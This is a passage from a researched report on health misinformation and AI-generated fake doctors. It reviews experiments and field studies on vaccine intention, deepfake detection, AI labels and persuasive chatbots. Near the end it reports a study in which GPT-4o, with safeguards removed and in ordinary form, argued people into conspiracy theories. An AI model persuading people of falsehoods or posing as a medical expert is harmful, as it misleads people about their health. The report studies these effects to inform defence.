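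A small number of people also spread much of the misinformation. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (Yang, Pierri and colleagues, 2020) found that a minority of accounts had a strong influence on the spread of low-credibility COVID-19 links on both Twitter and Facebook, and that the platforms had verified many of those accounts. A similar pattern appeared in election news. *Studied on social media*, a news release from AAAS, the publisher of *Science*, describes a study of 664,391 American voters on Twitter during the 2020 election. Of these, 2,107 shared 80% of the fake news, and they reached about 5% of the voters on the platform.

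People who see a falsehood may not believe it. *Misinformation, Believability, and Vaccine Acceptance Over 40 Countries* (Singh, Lima and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from the summer of 2020 that asked more than 18,000 Facebook users about 11 false claims. About 61% had come across the claim that vaccines would carry tracking microchips. Between 6% and 37% of respondents, depending on the country, found the false claims believable, and finding them believable was much more strongly associated with vaccine hesitancy than having seen them.

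*The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 102 studies and found that estimates of misinformation's share of general online material about the vaccines ranged from 0.1% to 41.3%. This range probably owes more to definitions and search terms than to real differences. The index of Gallotti and colleagues is at least consistent, and *Socioeconomic Determinants of the COVID-19 Infodemics* (Bertani, Cortese and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 37 OECD countries over 2020 to 2022. Countries where people shared a wider variety of news sources had lower risk scores. That helps in guessing where fakes would spread furthest, but not how they would affect compliance.

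Comparing places by their vaccination rates does not solve the problem either. *Misinformation versus Facts* (Lyu, Zheng and Luo, 2021) matched nearly four million geotagged tweets to daily vaccinations in each US state from April to June 2021. It found no significant relationship between the share of users posting links to fake-news sites and the vaccination rate. However, each additional percentage point of users posting links to mainstream news was significantly associated with about 0.87 fewer new vaccinations per hundred people per day. This is hard to believe as a causal effect, since the whole country was then giving first doses to fewer than one person in a hundred each day. Something else about those states, or about that spring, must explain most of it.

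### Five posts, or one

Randomized experiments avoid these problems. Loomba and colleagues published the best-known one in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021. They surveyed 8,001 people in Britain and the United States in September 2020, before regulators in either country had approved a vaccine. At the start, 54.1% of British and 42.5% of American respondents said they would definitely accept one. According to a University of Washington summary, exposure to five misinformation posts lowered intent in this group by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States. Lyu and colleagues point out that the share leaning towards refusal also rose among participants who saw only correct information.

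The study could not replicate a real social media platform, as Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, said in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022) object to the questions participants had to answer after every post. These asked whether the post made them less inclined to get vaccinated, whether they agreed with it and whether they trusted it. Asking people five times in a row whether a post has put them off vaccination may itself help to put them off. The vaccine was also still hypothetical, so changing their minds had no practical consequences.

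De Saint Laurent and colleagues ran three experiments in June and early July 2021, when vaccines were available and the arguments about them were familiar. They hid the purpose from participants, who believed they were reacting to a range of news stories and answered the question about vaccination among others about exercise, screen time and giving to charity.

In the first experiment, 1,269 unvaccinated people from six mostly English-speaking countries each saw three headlines. One group's headlines included an invented anti-vaccine story, such as one about a Pfizer whistleblower dying in a suspicious crash. A second group's included an invented pro-vaccine story, and a control group saw only neutral true headlines. Afterwards, average intention to get vaccinated on a seven-point scale was 4.99 in the anti-vaccine group, 5.01 in the pro-vaccine group and 4.96 in the control group. People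 shown the anti-vaccine story were therefore no less willing on average to get vaccinated than the control group.

The researchers wrote true headlines for the second experiment, in case their invented ones had been unconvincing. Accurate news about rare blood clots did not significantly change intentions to get vaccinated either. The third experiment tested repetition on 1,548 people, some of whom saw the same false headline twice, about three days apart. Repetition made the anti-vaccine headlines more believable, raising their accuracy rating from 2.18 to 2.56 out of 5, but it did not lower intentions to get vaccinated. This is the clearest demonstration in the COVID-19 literature that people's beliefs can change without changing their intentions.

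The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the effect of a single post is likely to be small. If the five posts contributed equally to the six-point fall, each accounted for a little more than one point. With vaccination intention near 50%, a fall of 1.5 points is a standardized effect of about 0.04, and an experiment would need about 11,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions, as de Saint Laurent and colleagues did in most of their analyses, reduces that number to several thousand. Their first experiment had about 420 people per group, enough to detect effects of about 0.2. Their results rule out a large effect of one headline but are compatible with a fall of about a point.

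That cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimates leaned the other way. When the researchers pooled the first and third experiments, people who had seen any invented vaccine headline, for or against, scored 4.86 on intention, compared with 4.71 for the control group. The difference is small, and their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. One explanation they suggest is timing, because by June 2021 most people had formed an opinion, which is harder to change than to form. They add that a late mention of side effects may remind people of the argument that the benefits are larger.

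If timing explains the null results of mid-2021, those results offer little reassurance about the early months of a new pandemic, which would be the most dangerous. A new synthetic expert would then have the most influence before a vaccine exists and before fact-checkers know what to look for.

There are fewer experiments on measures other than vaccination, and their results are just as mixed. De Saint Laurent and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3,746 people by two of their team. A false headline that the authorities were using a contact-tracing app to monitor people cut intentions to download it by 5%, while a vaccine conspiracy headline had no significant effect on vaccination. Perhaps people had fewer fixed opinions about the app than about vaccines. Van der Linden and colleagues cite another experiment, in which reading a COVID-19 conspiracy theory reduced people's intention to keep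 their distance from others but had a much smaller effect on their interest in safe ways of socialising.

### Persuasion multiplied by views

The total impact of a one-point effect per headline depends on how many people saw the headline. Allen, Watts and Rand counted views in a 2024 *Science* paper, *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, which is the closest anyone has come to calculating r × p for a whole country.

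MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how researchers first showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some from mainstream outlets and some known to be false, and measured the effect on intention to get vaccinated. False claims lowered intention by 1.5 percentage points, according to *Study*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. The one feature that reliably predicted how much a headline lowered intention was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health, whether or not the headline was true.

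This result let the researchers predict the effects of vaccine links on Facebook, which could not all be tested in a survey. They used ratings from ordinary people and language-processing software to estimate how harmful each link made the vaccine look, then predicted its effect from that estimate. They did this for 13,206 links that circulated widely in the first three months of 2021, as the American vaccine rollout began.

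Finally, the researchers multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of people who had viewed it, using Facebook's data on about 233 million American users. Together, the links had 2.7 billion views, or 11 to 12 per user. Flagged misinformation accounted for 8.7 million of these views, or 0.3%. Links from outlets with low credibility ratings, a broader category, accounted for 5.1%.

Flagged content lowered vaccination intention by an average of 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged content that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

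Spread over 233 million users, the flagged links' 8.7 million views come to 0.037 each, or one view for every 27 people. Multiplying 0.037 by 1.5 points gives 0.056 points, close to the published figure. The unflagged links had 46 times the total effect with less effect per view, so they must have had more than 400 million views, which is still only about two per person over three months. A single *Chicago Tribune* story, about the doctor who died after his vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

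A few assumptions in the multiplication probably make the result too large. It assumes that a headline glimpsed in a feed has the same effect as one a survey participant is asked to read. It also assumes that the effects of successive headlines add up, although a second frightening story may have little additional effect on someone who has just seen one. The effect was measured within minutes, but the calculation assumes that it lasts until the person's turn for a vaccine comes. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that users who missed these links would have seen other sceptical stories instead.

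VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* notes that the data covered only links, not videos, photographs or text posted directly on Facebook, so the total is a lower bound. The omission is serious for this forecast because a synthetic doctor normally appears in a video posted directly on the platform. The 2.28-point estimate covers newspaper stories and websites, and the effect of video on American vaccination in early 2021 remains unmeasured.

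As a rough estimate, if synthetic experts in a future pandemic increased views of sceptical content by a tenth and were as persuasive as those headlines, vaccination intention would fall by an average of about 0.2 points. A fall of a full point would require them to increase those views by nearly half. That is conceivable on a platform where a third or more of popular health videos are already AI-generated, but most of those videos sell remedies and never mention a vaccine.

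### From intention to behaviour

MIT Sloan reports that Allen, Watts and Rand also estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated had users not seen the sceptical content. A fall of 2.28 percentage points in vaccination intention among 233 million users is about 5.3 million people who no longer intended to get the vaccine. Dividing 3 million by 5.3 million gives an intention-to-behaviour ratio of about 0.56.

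The ratio is an assumption within the estimate, since nobody observed those 3 million people. Allen calls the figure "back-of-the-envelope" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). It is also rounded. If the unrounded estimate was between 2.5 and 3.5 million, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.66.

Other research supports a value near one half. In 2006 the psychologists Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, intention changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a ratio of 0.55. Few of the experiments concerned vaccines, and most aimed to encourage a behaviour, which may work differently from discouraging one.

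The ratio is the difference in vaccination rates between people who intend to get vaccinated and people who do not. If 80% of the first group eventually get vaccinated, and 24% of the second group do because an employer requires it or a relative makes the appointment, then moving one person from the first group to the second lowers the expected number of vaccinations by 0.56. Mandates lower the ratio by raising vaccination among people who did not intend to get the vaccine. Clinics that are hard to reach also lower it, because fewer of the people who intend to get vaccinated manage to do so. The 0.56 therefore applies to a country where the vaccine was free and, by the summer of 2021, easy to get.

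The ratio is probably lower for isolation, because money and childcare problems already kept many people from isolating, whatever they intended. Allen, Watts and Rand's figures allow an estimate for vaccines, but no one has made one for isolation, and using the vaccine figure of 0.56 would probably overstate the harm.

Few studies have measured behaviour directly. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a comparison of 166 countries from 2000 to 2018, in which each extra point on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation on social media was associated with a two-percentage-point drop in the average vaccination rate, year over year. Countries that attract foreign disinformation differ from others in many ways, so the figure is weaker evidence of a causal effect than it looks.

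### Two hosts on one channel

The best evidence on behaviour comes from American television. In February 2020, the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told viewers that the virus was a serious threat, while Sean Hannity, whose show aired an hour later on the same channel, played it down until mid-March. The two audiences were similar in age and politics, so comparing them comes close to an experiment on the effect of the message.

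*Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn et al., 2020) reports a survey of more than 1,000 Fox viewers over the age of 55. Hannity's viewers changed their behaviour, for instance by washing their hands more or cancelling travel, several days later than other Fox viewers, while Carlson's viewers did so earlier. The researchers also found that counties where Hannity's audience was one standard deviation larger relative to Carlson's had roughly 30% more cases by mid-March and more than 20% more deaths by the end of the month. The gap stopped growing after Hannity changed his tone.

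Counties with many Hannity viewers may differ from others in other ways. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that people in some places habitually watch more television in Hannity's time slot, whatever is on. Where this habit is strong and Fox is popular, more people watch Hannity for reasons unrelated to the virus, and the result held up when the researchers used this difference in viewing.

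Simonov and colleagues (2020), in *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News*, used a different natural experiment. Cable companies give channels different numbers in different towns, and viewers are more likely to watch a channel with a low number. The researchers isolated the extra Fox viewing caused by a favourable channel position and measured distancing with mobile phone location data. They estimated that a 10% increase in Fox viewership lowered people's propensity to stay at home by about 1.3 percentage points. This is one of the few estimates of a media source's effect on distancing itself, rather than on what people said about it.

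Pinna, Picard and Goessmann applied the channel-position method to vaccination in *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (2022). For each additional hour a week that the average household watched Fox, there were 0.35 to 0.76 fewer full vaccinations per hundred people per week in May and June 2021. Over the two months, that comes to about three to six fewer people fully vaccinated per hundred, although an extra hour a week is a large increase for the average household.

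These effects are larger than any in the headline experiments, probably because regular viewers had far more exposure. They spent an hour a night, for years, with a host they liked, while a headline takes two seconds to read. The television studies are therefore better evidence of what a trusted and familiar source can do than of the effect of misinformation as such. Much of what Fox broadcast was opinion that no fact-checker would have flagged, and the estimates for vaccination and distancing cover the channel's whole output, not its false statements alone.

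"Dr Martin Hale", the invented lung specialist, does not have that relationship with his audience after one video, but a synthetic doctor who posts every day for a year to a million followers might have something like it. That possibility is the main reason to consider the television results as well as experiments with single posts when estimating p.

### When the advice itself is poison

Misinformation can also hurt people without making them less willing to follow official advice. In early 2020 a rumour spread in Iran that drinking alcohol protects against the coronavirus. Iran bans alcohol for its Muslim majority, so people drank bootleg alcohol, some of which contained methanol, a poison that destroys the optic nerve. *COVID-19–Related Infodemic and Its Impact on Public Health* (Islam et al., 2020) reported about 800 deaths, 5,876 people in hospital and 60 cases of complete blindness.

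It is uncertain how many of those people drank because of the rumour. Iran had seen mass methanol poisonings before the pandemic, and some of the victims would have been drinking anyway. But the scale was far outside the normal range. The causal chain is also short, since the false advice was to drink alcohol, and tracing it doesn't require an estimate of how often intentions lead to behaviour.

A forecast limited to vaccination, distancing and isolation would miss these methanol deaths. Synthetic doctors mostly sell remedies, so harm from remedies may be more common than harm from ignoring those three measures, although few remedies are as dangerous as methanol.

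True information can also do damage. Cinelli and colleagues recall that in March 2020 CNN reported a planned lockdown of Lombardy, in northern Italy, hours before the prime minister announced it. People crowded onto southbound trains to leave before it began, possibly taking the virus with them. Fact-checkers would have had no grounds to flag the story, because it was accurate.

### Is the harm overstated?

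Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (*Nature*, 2024), Budak and colleagues argue that public debate exaggerates the problem. They write that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe of people strongly motivated to seek it out. They also think commentators are too quick to blame recommendation algorithms and social media for wider social problems. They want platforms held accountable for exposure among this fringe, and more research outside the rich democracies, because misinformation may do more harm in other countries.

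Ecker and colleagues replied to this argument, which others had also made, in *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2024). They dispute both of its main claims, arguing that the prevalence of misinformation is not negligible under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that experiments and natural experiments show it changes beliefs and behaviour. They worry that policymakers will take "overstated" to mean "safe to ignore".

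Much of this disagreement is about what counts as misinformation. In the Facebook study, content flagged by fact-checkers lowered vaccination intention by 0.05 percentage points, so Budak and colleagues are right that the effect was minor if only flagged content counts. If misinformation also includes headlines that imply a harm nobody has established, the effect was as much as 2.28 points, and Ecker and colleagues have the better case. Duncan Watts worked on both the Facebook study and the paper with Budak, and the two are consistent. He told Penn Engineering that the literature had almost universally overlooked information that is "merely biased".

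Van der Linden and colleagues, two of whom worked with Ecker, defend the broad definition by arguing that the most problematic information is often not completely false, and that false claims from mainstream outlets are likely to do more damage than the same claims from the fringe. In practice, though, the broad definition includes accurate newspaper reporting. A platform that suppressed the *Tribune* story would be suppressing news about a real death and a real investigation. Allen, Watts and Rand acknowledge that there is no straightforward way to weigh free expression against the harm.

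The disagreement about causes is harder to settle by defining terms. If most people who see anti-vaccine content went looking for it, they had probably already made up their minds, and showing them more of it changes little. The averages in the Facebook study do not address this, because they apply the same predicted effect to a convinced refuser and an undecided parent. The television studies partly address it, because people who watch more Fox because of its channel number did not go looking for doubts about the virus, and their behaviour changed anyway. The 54.9 million views of the *Tribune* headline are also far too many to come from a fringe.

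Neither side's figures apply easily to synthetic experts. Recommendation feeds show fake doctors to people who never looked for them, which weakens the low-exposure argument. But the inclusive definition would also count the fake doctors' videos about earwax as misinformation, though these don't threaten compliance.

Moderation also helped keep exposure down to 0.3%. According to AAAS, flagging and debunking by Facebook's fact-checkers curbed the impact of conspicuous falsehoods in 2021. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. In the next pandemic, false claims with the same 1.5-point effect per view might reach many more than one in 27 Americans.

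## Whether a fake expert persuades as well as a real one

The 1.5-point effect per view came from headlines that people read without seeing a doctor. A synthetic expert might have a larger effect, depending on how much a doctor adds to a health message and how much of that added effect remains when the doctor is fake. Researchers tested real doctors in very large field trials during COVID-19. There is less evidence on synthetic experts, and much of it concerns subjects other than health.

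### What real doctors' videos achieved

Before Thanksgiving and Christmas 2020, US health officials asked Americans to stay at home. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, tested whether doctors could persuade people to follow that advice. Six doctors recorded 20-second videos on their smartphones for the first holiday, and nine doctors and nurses did so for the second. The researchers ran the videos as Facebook advertisements in 820 counties across 13 states. In a randomly chosen half of the counties they showed the videos in three-quarters of the postal areas, and in the other half they showed them in one-quarter. The advertisements reached about 12 million people at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas, and each person received about three.

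According to Facebook's location data, people in the heavily targeted counties travelled about 1 percentage point less in the three days before each holiday, measured against February 2020. On the holiday itself, about 72% of people in both groups of counties left home. In the two weeks starting five days after each holiday, postal areas that received the videos recorded 3.5% fewer infections than those that did not (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.2%).

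The travel figure probably understates the effect, because it compares counties with three-quarters coverage to counties with one-quarter. Comparing full coverage with none might double it. The fall in infections is harder to believe. Only about 13% of the showings were watched for three seconds or more, and about 1.5% for at least fifteen. Such brief viewing seems unlikely to have prevented one infection in thirty, so the true effect may well lie towards the lower end of the interval.

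After some hostile comments at Thanksgiving, the researchers dropped 60 rural, strongly Republican counties from the Christmas round in case the videos backfired there. In the remaining counties, the videos had similar effects in Republican and Democratic areas.

The trial could not show how much of the effect came from the speakers being doctors, because no group saw a teacher or a plumber read the same script. A reminder from anyone might have worked just as well. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (Rani, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which lay messengers raised demand for vaccines as much as experts did.

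*Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) pooled 819 smaller randomized experiments with COVID-19 vaccine advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Between December 2020 and November 2021, 174 health organisations ran these experiments and spent $39.4 million. Meta, which owns both platforms, withheld the advertisements from a random control group and surveyed some people in that group and some in the group eligible to see them. The pool contains nearly every such experiment, so successful ones are not over-represented. Of the four researchers, one was a Meta employee, one a contractor and one a former consultant, and the company paid for part of the work.

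On average, the advertisements raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%, at a cost of $3.41 per person influenced. The largest gain, 1.23 points, was in knowing where to get a vaccine. Willingness to get vaccinated rose by 0.10 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers also estimated a cost of $5.68 per additional vaccination, using the relationship between survey answers and vaccination rates across US counties. This estimate assumes that people whose views an advertisement has just changed behave like people who already held favourable views, which seems too optimistic given the near-zero result for willingness.

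Suppose the supplement seller behind "Dr Martin Hale" spent $1 million on advertisements, and that false advertisements worked as well as true ones. At $3.41 per person, he could change the survey answers of about 290,000 people, or 0.6% of the 50 million adults in that example. Changing an answer on willingness to get vaccinated cost $17.14, so he could change about 58,000 of those, or 0.12%. Cheap AI video would not lower either price, because both cover only what advertisers paid to place their messages. Hale's videos would cost less per viewer only if a platform recommended them for free.

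### How united doctors appear to be

The largest effect in the trials came from a message in which no doctor appeared. For *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors through the national medical chamber in February 2021. About 90% trusted the approved vaccines, and about the same share intended to have one. In a broadly representative sample of 2,101 adults, the most common guess was that 50% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the average guess was 61%.

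The researchers showed a random half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers, then followed everyone for nine months. Between July and November, when any adult could get the vaccine, 70% to 75% of the control group had got it. The rate was 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points higher among people who had seen the charts, depending on which starting differences the researchers adjusted for. The gap remained at the end of November. To check that people were telling the truth, the researchers compared their answers with a separate agency's survey and with official vaccination certificates.

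Two weeks after people saw the charts, stated intention was only about 3 points higher than in the control group, so behaviour changed at least as much as intention did. In other research, behaviour changed about half as much as intention. Chance could explain part of the difference, as could timing, since many people could not yet get a vaccine when they were asked about their intentions.

Fake doctors could lower people's estimates of how many doctors trust a vaccine. A viewer who finds none of them convincing may still conclude that the profession is split. Malkoç uses "synthetic chorus effect" to mean the rapid creation of many seemingly independent sources that support one false claim. In the Czech trial, people who saw the charts later estimated the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines, and their estimate was 5 percentage points higher than the control group's. If many fakes lowered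 that estimate by 1 point, and vaccination fell in the same proportion as it rose in the trial, it would fall by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

That figure is speculative. The charts may have worked in other ways too, and participants read them as part of a survey, with more attention than most people give to a social media feed. Fakes may also add little to existing doubt. Bartoš and colleagues suspect that journalists had already created the impression that doctors were split by pairing a supportive expert with a sceptical one, a practice called false balance. A public that already thinks half of doctors object might not be much more alarmed by a few more objectors.

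### Why a false message may not mirror a true one

A forecast can reasonably start by assuming that a false expert video does about as much harm as a true one does good. Evidence from Facebook suggests that this would mean a shift of about a percentage point or less in a population that sees several short videos. There are reasons to expect either more or less harm than this.

The good campaigns repeated advice that most people had already heard from governments, employers and the news, so they had few people left to persuade. A claim that the vaccine damages the heart would be new to many viewers. It would also imply that the vaccine harms people, which was the feature that best predicted a headline's effect in the Facebook study by Allen, Watts and Rand. Discouraging messages are also easier to follow, because getting vaccinated means booking an appointment and turning up, while skipping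 it takes no effort. Similarly, people who hear a doctor say that a cough is harmless can go to work as usual instead of isolating.

A fake doctor may persuade less than a real one because false advice has to compete with the advice of real doctors, who support one another. Facebook also reviewed and approved the holiday videos before running them, and it might reject a false advertisement. Attitudes to vaccination also seem hard to change. Athey and colleagues compare their average effect, about 1% of the baseline, with an effect of about 10% on intention to buy in a similar pool of commercial advertising experiments. The same resistance to persuasion may limit how many people a fake doctor could turn against a vaccine.

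Fake experts probably do more harm than good in the first weeks of an outbreak, when people are still forming opinions and few real doctors know enough to contradict a fake one.

### Whether people can spot a synthetic doctor

A fake that viewers recognise would presumably be less persuasive, but most people are poor at recognising them. Malkoç cites studies in which listeners correctly identified cloned voices only about 60% of the time, and took the clone and the real person for the same speaker in about 80% of trials. The second result matters most when a fake impersonates a well-known doctor, whose voice the audience may remember, since an invented doctor only has to pass as human.

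Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, asked 1,200 Americans to judge 15 images as real or fake. Untrained participants identified 61% of the fakes and 84% of the real images. Those who had first seen a short guide to common flaws, with example pictures, identified 74% of the fakes and 80% of the real images. The researchers conclude that their guides did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their data are consistent with this guide lowering recognition of real images by up to 9 percentage points. Two weeks later, the trained group identified 68% of the fakes and the untrained group 64%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

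Detection rates like these do not protect people well when fakes are common. The Korean list of popular health videos for older people had 24 videos with fake experts and six with real ones. If viewers caught 61% of the fakes and accepted 84% of the real experts, they would accept about nine fakes and five real doctors, so nearly two in three of the experts they believed to be real would be fake. In practice the share could be higher, because the participants knew they were looking for fakes and someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't looking for them. Video may give viewers more clues than a still image, but the generators have also improved since the experiment.

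A script is even harder to recognize as fake than a face. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged short health messages written in the style of tweets. They could not tell whether a person or GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had written them. They also rated false messages as true more often when GPT-3 had written them than when people had.

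### A fake family doctor as a witness

People may still believe a video after being told it is fake. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested this, along with the effect of a medical title, in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In each of two experiments, 1,250 British participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake, just under a minute long, of a woman on a podcast saying she saw a local politician at the wheel. A control group saw no video. Everyone rated the politician's guilt on a scale from −3 to 3, with "impossible to say" in the middle.

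In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the woman to some viewers as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local GP (family doctor), and to others as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Half of each group first read a warning that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its content was likely to be false.

Every group that watched the video thought the politician guiltier than the control group did. Even among people who had read the warning and heard about the fraud convictions, the video had about half the effect it had on people who had heard the GP introduction and read no warning. Based on a rough calculation from the published test statistics, the warning alone removed about 30% of the GP's effect, and replacing the GP with the socialite removed nearly 40%.

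Viewers thought the GP's video just as likely to be a deepfake as the socialite's, yet they rated its information as more reliable. The warning roughly halved this advantage. It should have removed it entirely, since a GP who never made the statement lends it no authority. The comparison exaggerates the value of a medical title, because the socialite was a convicted fraudster and the GP's advantage over someone with no reputation either way would presumably have been smaller.

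A witness statement resembles health advice in some ways. When Hale says he is seeing heart problems on his ward, he too is reporting something he claims to have witnessed and the viewer cannot check. His title should also count for more than Dr Patel's, because medical training is relevant to heart problems but not to identifying a driver.

In other respects the crime is a poor model. Participants had no earlier opinion of the fictional politician and heard no rival account. The researchers suggest that people kept relying on the accusation because, without it, they had no explanation of who had caused the crash. Most people already have an opinion about vaccines, and many can ask their own doctor. Participants also risked nothing by believing the witness, whereas someone who believes Hale gives up protection against a disease and may think harder before doing so. The experiment therefore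 probably overstates how much a single fake would influence people late in a pandemic. It may be a better guide to the first weeks, when people know as little about the new virus as the participants knew about the crash.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave the same woman either a British or an Indian accent, expecting the Indian accent to make her less credible to British participants. Instead, it made her accusation more convincing, and viewers were less likely to think the video was fake. The researchers suspect that people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily in an accent they know well, but the evidence for this is tentative because it rests on correlations they examined after seeing the result. If they are right, a synthetic doctor may be more convincing to viewers who seldom hear the accent it uses, such as people watching in their second language.

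### What labels do

Viewers in that experiment were warned that the content was probably false. The labels that platforms and laws require usually disclose only that AI made the content, and the evidence suggests that they have less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a short argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote all the arguments. The researchers told a third of the participants that the author was an expert AI model, a third that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author.

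The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference, even though about 95% of participants shown the AI label believed it. The confidence interval still allows for the possibility that the AI label reduced the arguments' effect by up to 1.7 points, or about 18%, compared with no label.

This result does not transfer directly to fake doctors. An argument about student athletes rests on reasons that are the same whoever wrote them, whereas Hale offers only his word as a doctor about patients he has seen. A viewer who takes in the label "made with AI" knows that the ward and the patients do not exist, and so has no reason left to believe him. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more when AI writes in a more personal, human-sounding style. They also found that older participants responded about 3 points less favourably to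 an argument labelled as AI than to one labelled as human. Many synthetic doctors are aimed at older people.

The evidence from the platforms is less encouraging. Commenters thanked the AI doctor in the ear-cleaning video despite its AI disclosure, which some may not have noticed and others may not have cared about. The labels and warnings in the experiments were hard to miss. Spearing and colleagues kept theirs on screen for at least five seconds and caution that real ones are often subtle, so a platform would probably achieve less than their 30% reduction.

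Labels can also backfire when platforms label only some content. People may assume that a video without a label is genuine, which researchers call the implied truth effect. TikTok had labelled almost none of the content from the accounts that AI Forensics studied, so a viewer who relied on labels would have trusted nearly all of it. Some experiments have instead found that warnings lower trust in both true and false content.

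A fake doctor whom nobody has exposed probably persuades about as well as a real one saying the same thing. A clear warning removes perhaps a third of the effect, and an ordinary AI label removes less. The forecast should therefore not set p much lower for synthetic experts than for human ones. The main weakness is that both estimates come from people judging a fictional crime and unfamiliar policies.

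### The missing experiment

No experiment described so far showed people a synthetic expert who opposed a real health measure and then recorded what those people did. A field study in Delhi comes close in some respects. Rani and colleagues randomly assigned 434 women with little schooling to three groups, two of which watched a 12-minute AI-generated video that corrected ten false beliefs about women's health. One group saw "Ganga Devi", who looked like a health worker from their own community, and the other saw "Amy", who looked Western and spoke the same Hindi script. Both presenters said at the start that they were artificial. The third group saw no video.

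Women who watched Ganga Devi improved by 0.12 and women who watched Amy by 0.06, on a scale from −1 (full belief in the misinformation) to +1 (full rejection). The gains lasted for the three weeks of the study. So an openly synthetic presenter can change people's health beliefs, and her appearance alone can affect the size of the change. Ganga Devi's advantage was largest for beliefs that the community reinforces, such as blaming women for infertility, and negligible for gaps in medical knowledge, such as how vaccines work.

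The researchers report that Ganga Devi closed 30% of the distance to full rejection, compared with the group that saw no video. This overstates her effect, because more than half of the gap existed before the video started. Measured by the women's own improvement, she closed about 15% of the distance. The study tested only a helpful message and measured only stated beliefs. Both presenters played health workers, so the study cannot show what a medical role adds.

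In the missing experiment, researchers would show three groups the same script discouraging a real measure, such as a booster dose. Each group would see a different speaker: a synthetic doctor, a real doctor or a synthetic layperson. A fourth group would see nothing, and researchers would then check vaccination records. One obstacle is that they would need about 33,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point fall in vaccination from 70%, and more than 130,000 to detect a half-point fall.

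Ethics is the greater obstacle. Researchers who deceive participants in a laboratory tell them the truth at the end, as Spearing and colleagues did. Doing so here would correct the false belief before it could affect whether participants get vaccinated, but withholding the truth would leave thousands of people with false medical advice during an outbreak.

A platform could avoid much of this problem by randomizing when it removes fake doctors that are already circulating. Moderators cannot review everything on the same day, so some removals will be delayed anyway. The platform could limit the reach of such videos in a random selection of postal areas first and in the rest a week later. It would not need individual vaccination records. Athey and colleagues note that privacy and legal constraints prevent advertisers from measuring vaccination status on the platform, but Breza and colleagues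 worked around a similar problem by using public health data to compare areas. Comparing vaccinations in the same way would measure how synthetic doctors affect whether people get vaccinated.

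## What persuasive chatbots do to health decisions

A chatbot built on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can ask people why they are hesitating and respond to their reasons for as long as they keep typing. It can also play a heart specialist for one person and a midwife for the next. The maker of a clip has to guess which worry will move most viewers, and someone who doubts "Dr Martin Hale", the invented lung specialist, cannot ask him a question.

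In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which features make a chatbot persuasive, in two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants wrote down the theory and their reasons for believing it, and most then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to talk them out of it. The researchers changed one feature at a time. The chatbot worked about as well when its replies were half as long, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. A single message tailored to the person's reasons also worked about as well as a conversation. Only forbidding the AI to use facts and arguments weakened the effect substantially.

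The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from having relevant evidence for whatever reason a person gives. An operator could post one tailored message as a reply to a comment, without having to persuade anyone to start a chat. But the participants had written out their reasons for the researchers, and few people do that in a comment.

### Arguing for the false side

Chatbots can also persuade people of false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o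 raised belief almost as much.

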